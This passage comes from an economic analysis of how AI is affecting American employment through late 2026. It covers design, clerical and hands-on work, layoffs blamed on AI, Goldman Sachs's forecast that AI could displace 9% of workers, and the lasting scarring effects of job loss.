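By late 2026 the weakness had reached ordinary employment. Lichtenberg reports that economists at Goldman Sachs see a drag on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology work. Outside manufacturing, industries that use more AI tend to have weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. Sarah Dong, one of the economists, wrote that AI's impact on the labour market had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

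This evidence comes from a few industries, and over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic could explain part of it. Firms also tend to cut marketing budgets when they expect sales to slow. The freelance studies make AI a more plausible cause in these fields because they found losses soon after the relevant tools appeared.

In Richmond's estimates, graphic design and software are among the occupations with the most elastic demand. If elastic demand were enough to protect designers, cheaper design should be creating more work for them. The supply of creative work has grown. Demirer and colleagues cite research finding that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. In another study they cite, a large influx of AI images into a stock picture marketplace crowded out established contributors.

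A café owner who makes her own menu with an image generator produces one more design but doesn't pay a designer. Designers benefit only when cheaper production brings in clients who still want a professional, perhaps to give a whole company a consistent look or to make sure that a picture doesn't copy someone else's. A bad poster also does much less harm than a bad translation in a hospital, so design clients have less reason to pay for a professional who will take responsibility for the work.

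SIEPR describes an experiment in which less skilled writers produced better stories with AI's help, but the stories resembled one another more than those that people wrote alone. This similarity may preserve some demand for people, because advertisers pay to stand out. It probably helps the most original writers and designers more than those who do routine work.

### Clerical and administrative workers

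Data entry, bookkeeping, scheduling and routine correspondence are among the tasks AI could most easily take over. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reports that data-entry workers and bookkeepers use AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as people in less exposed jobs, but still for only a fraction of the tasks it could do.

Richmond's study, on which that article is based, doesn't quite show this. It matches work-related ChatGPT conversations to tasks, and then to the occupations that usually do those tasks, without data on users' actual jobs. If a sales manager has ChatGPT write a letter, the study counts that as AI use in secretarial work. If this is common, some of the recorded use comes from people who no longer need to ask a secretary. The study also covers only consumer use of ChatGPT in late 2025, so, like the Claude records, it can miss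 the use of AI in office software.

Clerical jobs were disappearing long before chatbots. Employment of accounting clerks fell by an average of about 1% a year between 1980 and 2018. A continued fall in clerical employment is therefore not evidence of an AI effect by itself, because it would have to speed up. The US government's projection for bookkeeping and auditing clerks implies a slower fall, of about 0.6% a year to 2034.

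The payroll data give some reason to worry. Many exposed jobs that don't require a degree are clerical, including office clerks, receptionists and bank tellers. Among occupations with few graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers as old as 30. They suggest that experience may protect people without a degree less than it protects graduates. That is plausible for routine work, where a 30-year-old clerk may know little more than a 23-year-old. Wilkins also mentions an October memo in which Goldman Sachs said AI's effects had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

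Demand for clerical work is probably inelastic, since a company has a certain number of invoices to pay whatever it costs to process them. There is also usually little need for a person to do the work, except where the law requires one. Court reporters have some of the highest exposure scores of any occupation, but in most American jurisdictions a human still has to certify the transcript.

### Hands-on work

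Employment has followed a different pattern in occupations where AI can't yet do much of the work. Among home health aides, who help elderly and disabled people with washing, dressing and meals, employment has grown most for the youngest workers, according to the Stanford dashboard. Employment trends differ little by age among stock clerks, who are also in a low-exposure group. AI has also created physical work. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment connected to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, compared with the trend in other construction, although that work ends when the buildings are finished.

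People in jobs with low exposure to AI can still lose work in an ordinary slump. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose from 4.5% to 5.1% among people in the jobs where Richmond expects the least immediate change, but only from 3.3% to 3.6% among people in jobs with a high risk of automation.

Robots could also affect jobs that involve physical work. In a survey reported by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia expected to use more robotics and autonomous vehicles within three years, and the gap between current and expected use was relatively large. Such plans are often delayed. Stock clerks would probably be affected well before home health aides, because a robot that moves boxes in a warehouse is much easier to build than one that can help a frail person out of the bath.

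### The five kinds of work compared

Nobody has measured the elasticity of demand for these occupations directly, so that column in the table is a judgement based on how people buy each service. A "responsible person" is someone whom the law or clients require to approve the work or answer for mistakes.

| Work | Labour AI saves | Elasticity of demand | Need for a responsible person | Evidence of loss so far |
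|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | High for routine questions | Probably low | Weak, except for difficult complaints | Fewer workers aged 22 to 30, more older ones |
| Software | High for writing code, about 23% per release | Low for consumer apps, perhaps high for business software | Moderate, but firms are automating some review | Fewer young developers, slow growth overall |
| Translation | High for ordinary text | High for translated text, much lower for paid translators | Strong in courts and hospitals, weak elsewhere | Slower job growth from 2010 to 2023 |
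| Marketing, writing and design | High for drafts and simple images | High for text and images, uncertain for professionals' work | Mostly weak | Fewer freelance jobs, and weaker employment in late 2026 |
| Clerical work | High in principle, little recorded use | Probably low | Weak, except where the law requires a person | Long decline before AI, some recent losses among the young |

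## Layoffs blamed on AI and losses still to come

Companies sometimes say they are laying people off because of AI, though that may not be the real reason. American employers blamed AI for a little over 200,000 job cuts between 2023 and late 2026, a tiny share of all layoffs. Economists at Goldman Sachs think the larger losses are still to come, most likely in a recession.

### Announced job cuts

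The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Every month it collects layoff announcements and sorts them by industry and by the reason the employer gave, and it has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023. Its *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) gives 38,579 cuts blamed on AI for that month, the highest number so far. By October the figure had fallen to 1,265. In November it jumped to 20,992, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

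| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | Blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| March | 60,620 | about 15,200 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

From January to November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, about a fifth of all the cuts they announced. The total since 2023 is 214,218. Goldman Sachs's separate count reached 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. The Chicago firm's total up to October works out at about 193,000, so the two counts agree fairly well.

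These numbers are small next to ordinary layoffs. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, about 1% of their workers, and that was fewer than usual. At the same rate, there would have been about 67 million layoffs over the 42 months of Goldman's count. The cuts blamed on AI are 0.3% of that, or roughly four days of layoffs. Even in May, the record month, they were only 2.4% of a normal month's layoffs.

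However, announced layoffs for all reasons averaged only about 63,000 a month in 2026, or 4% of the 1.6 million layoffs that took place. A dentist who lets a receptionist go doesn't issue a press release, as a large company cutting 2,000 jobs would. AI almost certainly causes far less than a fifth of all layoffs, the share blamed on it in the announcements, because big technology companies make up so much of the announced total. A fifth of all layoffs would be about 330,000 a month. But the 0.3% figure is a minimum in one respect, because it includes no unannounced layoffs caused by AI.

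### Wrong labels and missing losses

The monthly figures swing too much to measure AI's effect on jobs. Layoffs tend to fall in summer, and the exchange operator CME Group notes that the figures are not seasonally adjusted. But AI's share of the cuts also fell, from 40% to 3% in five months, while more firms were adopting AI and the models were improving.

In November, Procter & Gamble announced plans to cut 20–30% of the jobs in its supply operations by 2030, partly because of AI, according to *Human Resources Director*. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 15,790 announced cuts for Ohio that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble is based in Ohio, and the firm behind the report sometimes assigns cuts to a company's headquarters rather than to the place where people work. One company's plan for the next four years may therefore account for a large part of November's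 jump. The count treats cuts planned for next week the same as cuts planned for 2030, and it includes some people who will retire early.

Companies also choose which reason to give for layoffs. An executive who hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient with AI. Critics call this "AI washing". Outsiders can't easily check whether AI caused the cuts, and the executive may not know either. Companies can also understate AI's role. The firm's list of reasons includes restructuring (52,249 cuts from January to May) and cost-cutting (32,659), and a company that is reorganising around AI but fears bad publicity could honestly give either reason.

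Some companies cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said of the firm's April layoff figures that the money for these jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work, according to CME Group. Companies worldwide are investing more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026. Suppose a software company dismisses 100 marketing staff and spends their salaries on computing power. They lost their jobs because of AI, even though it isn't doing their work. The company may hire again if it later spends less on computing or finds that it needs the marketing. If AI had taken over the work, the jobs probably wouldn't come back.

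The largest omission from layoff counts is jobs that companies never fill, which seem to account for most of the employment shortfall among young workers in the Stanford payroll data. Goldman Sachs' economists have tried to estimate AI's whole effect by comparing employment in exposed industries with its earlier trend. In April, the bank's *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) put the net loss at roughly 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, enough to raise the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. By June the bank's estimate was about 11,000 a month. AI's effect is hard to separate from those of interest rates and pandemic over-hiring, so both estimates are uncertain. If they are about right, AI has been removing less than 0.2% of American jobs a year.

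### What workers report

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 employed American adults, which the polling company YouGov ran online from 30 July to 4 August 2026. YouGov asked them whether, since 2023, they had "lost a job due to AI", for example because AI had automated the tasks of their previous job. About 3% said yes and 95% said no. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, writes in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) that he was surprised so few had lost a job to AI.

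About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, such as labelling data, and 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion.

If the 3 percent figure holds for all employed Americans, it represents about 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count of announced cuts. Unannounced layoffs may explain part of the gap. Error probably explains another part, and it matters a lot when the true share is small. If one respondent in 50 said yes by mistake, two-thirds of the yeses would be wrong. Only about 38 people said yes, so chance alone could move the result by a percentage point in either direction.

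The survey also left out everyone who was out of work at the time, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and hadn't found another. These are the people AI has hurt most. People who join online survey panels may also do more of their work on a computer than others. I wouldn't put much weight on the 3%, except as a sign that the announced cuts may miss a lot.

### Why the losses might wait for a recession

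Low layoffs in 2026 are consistent with AI removing few jobs. Joseph Briggs, who leads global economics research at Goldman Sachs, thinks they are also consistent with AI job losses that won't come until a recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his argument, which he published on 22 October.

A firm with rising sales has little reason to go through a painful reorganisation, even if its software could already do some people's work. Managers may also like having staff. Richard Hanania, who doubts Amodei's forecast, lists eight reasons why a manager might keep people whose reports AI could write, including having someone to boss around and someone to share the blame (Lichtenberg quotes several of them). Hanania thinks this limits how many jobs AI will remove. But it fits Briggs's argument equally well, because a company can afford staff it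 doesn't need only while it is making money. When sales fall, it cuts the jobs it can do without, and it doesn't refill them when sales recover.

Briggs has three pieces of historical evidence:

- The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, stayed about level while the economy was growing. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never returned to its earlier level.
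- When technology raised an industry's productivity, unemployment rose by an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points if the national rate was already rising.
- In 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each point that national unemployment rose.

Part of the last figure reflects recession rather than technology, because most occupations lose jobs in a recession. If employment everywhere falls by about 1% for each percentage point that unemployment rises, only three of those four percentage points are related to technology. The failure of routine jobs to come back is better evidence of technology's effect, but it comes from only four recessions, and a pandemic had closed offices and shops in the last one.

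A recession may speed up the loss of clerical work, but routine jobs can also disappear while the economy is growing. *The AI Jobs ‘Bloodbath’ That Keeps Getting Postponed* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites figures compiled by The Economist showing that the number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell by about 20% in the three years after late 2022, and the number of insurance claims clerks by about 13%. There was no recession in that period, and the United States added roughly 3 million white-collar jobs.

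### How Goldman arrives at 9%

Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers during the transition. He multiplies two numbers. The first is Goldman's forecast that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. The second comes from history. When technology raised productivity by 1%, the share of workers who left their jobs rose by a cumulative 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, and the hiring rate fell by about 0.2 points, according to a Chinese summary of the note by 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位*. That gives

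displaced workers = 15 × 0.6 = 9%

and an additional drag from slower hiring of 15 × 0.2 = 3%. With the lower value of 0.5, the first result would be 7.5%, which is presumably why Briggs says "up to".

Nine percent of the labour force is about 15 million people. In a Goldman Sachs podcast, Briggs said he expects them to lose their jobs over ten years, so about 1.5 million would have to find new work each year. Employers already lay off more people than that every month. He therefore expects the unemployment rate to rise by less than one percentage point in any year. He also expects nearly everyone to find work again. The American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. If it created 5% more, that would add another 1.5 million a year.

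How much unemployment rises depends heavily on how quickly AI raises productivity. In Goldman's historical data, each 1% of extra productivity raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points for about two years. A 15% gain spread evenly over ten years would add 1.5% a year and raise unemployment by about half a point. The same gain over three years would add 5% a year and raise unemployment by 1.5 to 2 points in the first year.

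Both of Briggs's numbers are uncertain. The 15% is a forecast, and productivity would rise by far more if AI became able to do most office work, as Amodei expects. The 0.6 comes from earlier technologies, which took over fewer kinds of task and left displaced workers more jobs to move into. It also counts resignations as well as dismissals.

Goldman's estimate has already risen. In August 2025, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) put the displaced share at 6% to 7%, with a range of 3% to 14% under other assumptions. The bank repeated the lower figure in January 2026 (Fortune (2026)). The productivity forecast stayed at 15%, so the increase comes entirely from assuming that more people lose their jobs for each 1% gain in productivity. The newer method counts everyone who leaves a job, while the unemployment rate misses people who quickly find another one or stop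 looking.

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, expects that 6 to 16 million American workers may need to change occupation by 2035. The midpoint is 11 million, or about 7% of employees, which is similar to Goldman's forecast. But McKinsey counts only workers who change occupation, so a bookkeeper who loses her job and becomes a bookkeeper at another firm is included in Goldman's estimate and not in McKinsey's. Acemoglu gave a lower figure on the same podcast as Briggs, but it was for net losses, after subtracting the jobs that AI creates.

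| Forecast | What it counts | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, August 2025 | Workers displaced | 6–7% (range 3–14%) | The transition to AI |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Workers displaced | Up to 9%, about 15 million | About ten years |
| McKinsey | Workers who may need a new occupation | 6–16 million | To 2035 |
| Acemoglu | Net job losses | Less than 2–4% | Five years |

None of these is close to the unemployment rates in Amodei's forecast, and Briggs rejects the idea that AI will leave large numbers of people permanently out of work. Acemoglu, though, expects bigger net losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers.

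### What would count against the forecast

Goldman's forecast is very hard to refute, because a rise in layoffs would count as confirmation, while continued low layoffs could be explained by saying the recession hasn't come yet. The title of the AEI article makes this complaint plainly. People who have been warning of mass layoffs since 2023 have had to move their predicted dates before.

Goldman has also pushed back a forecast of job losses. In January 2026 its economists predicted that employment in the industries most exposed to AI would fall by at least 20,000 a month during the year. Their later estimates of AI's effect were about half that size. In October, employment growth in those industries had fallen only about 10,000 short of its long-run trend over the previous three months, and hiring for AI-related construction roughly offset the shortfall. In November they wrote that the larger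 effect would come after 2027. Two of the bank's economists had already said in October 2025 that the full consequences might not appear until a recession, so the recession argument Briggs makes predates the failed prediction.

The best test of this argument is the next recession. If Briggs is right, office jobs with high exposure to AI should fall by more than they did in earlier recessions of the same depth, and stay down after the economy recovers. If they fall no further than jobs AI can't do, or if firms rehire clerks and junior analysts within a few years, the theory is wrong. Layoffs during the recession wouldn't be enough evidence on their own, because companies will have good reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

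If there is no recession, economists can still test Goldman's forecast against productivity. By Goldman's arithmetic, each 1% that AI adds to productivity should lead about a million people to lose or leave their jobs. If economists agree in 2031 that AI has raised productivity by 5%, about 5 million people should have lost or left their jobs as a result. If the number is far lower, Goldman's estimate of job losses is too high. If productivity hasn't risen much by then, the 15% forecast was too optimistic, and most of the predicted losses won't happen.

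In the 25 disrupted occupations, employment fell by about 25% on average in five years, and by nearly 60% among people who developed photographs. Goldman chose occupations that technology had hit hardest, so the 25% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Most of the decline came from more people leaving or losing jobs. The rate of departures rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, while hiring fell in only 13, by 0.7 points. The Stanford payroll data instead show less hiring and no wave of departures. Either AI works differently from the older technologies, or the main phase of disruption hasn't started. If exposed occupations kept shrinking for another five years only because firms hired less, that would count against Goldman's account.

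The US economy showed a few signs of weakness in November 2026. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, although unemployment fell to 4%. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts, more than in any earlier month on record, including November 2008. Allstate, one of the largest insurers, cited AI as a factor. Insurance involves a lot of routine office work, so it should be one of the first industries to bear out Briggs's theory. But one month of weak data doesn't establish a recession, and companies cited market and economic conditions more often than AI as the reason for job cuts.

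### After a job loss

Exposure scores, even good ones, leave out what happens to workers after they lose their jobs. A worker who is less likely to lose a job can still have a larger expected loss. For example, a worker with a 10% chance of a job loss that would cost her $5,000 has an expected loss of $500, while one with a 5% chance of a job loss that would cost him $40,000 has an expected loss of $2,000.

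The Goldman economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels looked at what happened to workers in earlier waves of automation. They used government surveys that had followed more than 20,000 people for decades, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980 they identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment most, then compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with everyone else. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, reports the results:

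- People who had lost a job to technology took about a month longer to find another than people who had lost jobs in more stable occupations, and their pay fell by over 3% more when they did.
- Over the next ten years their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and by 5 points less than those of other people who had.
- In a recession they spent about three more weeks out of work, on top of the usual difference, and were more likely to give up looking.

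Suppose someone earns $50,000 and her pay would have grown by 20% in ten years, to $60,000. If she lost her job to technology, she would be earning about $55,000 by then instead. The main reason is that people who lose jobs this way move into less skilled work. A typesetter's skills, for example, lose their value everywhere at once, so he can't do the same job for another printer. Those who lost a job between the ages of 25 and 35 also bought homes later, which left them with less wealth, and were less likely to be married.

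Younger, urban and college-educated workers lost only about half as much as other workers over the decade, because they changed occupation more easily and often moved into more analytical work. By October 2026, Goldman had found a similar pattern among people displaced from jobs exposed to AI. They took about five weeks longer to find work, and workers aged 35 and over were affected most (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

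This is compatible with the evidence that AI hurts beginners most, because Mei and Rindels studied only people who had lost a job, and many of today's graduates are having trouble getting a first one. A 23-year-old who never becomes an accountant doesn't appear in their data. A 50-year-old accountant is probably less likely to lose his job than she is to miss out on one, but he would probably be worse off if he did. It is also less clear that moving into analytical work will protect young people this time, since AI is good at analysis.

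People who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their job had about two percentage points more wage growth over the decade than those who didn't, and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of the difference may not come from the course, because people who sign up for one may be more energetic or have more savings.

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimated how well workers in 356 occupations would cope with losing their jobs. They scored each occupation on its workers' savings, how easily their skills transfer to other jobs, their age and the population density of where they live. Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Software developers and lawyers, for example,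 tend to have savings and skills that other employers want, and to live in big cities.

Another 6.1 million people, about 4% of the workforce, are both highly exposed and badly placed to adapt. Most do clerical and administrative work, and the large majority are women. They include office clerks, secretaries and receptionists, whose work has few of the protections that keep people employed in other exposed jobs.

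Like exposure scores, these are averages for whole occupations. A young developer with student debts may find it harder to cope with losing a job than a secretary whose husband earns a good salary. The index also describes what would happen if one person lost her job while everything else stayed the same. A secretary has the skills to work as a receptionist or claims clerk, but AI may be reducing those jobs too. If the losses come in a recession, as Briggs expects, she will also compete for those jobs with many other people who were just laid off.
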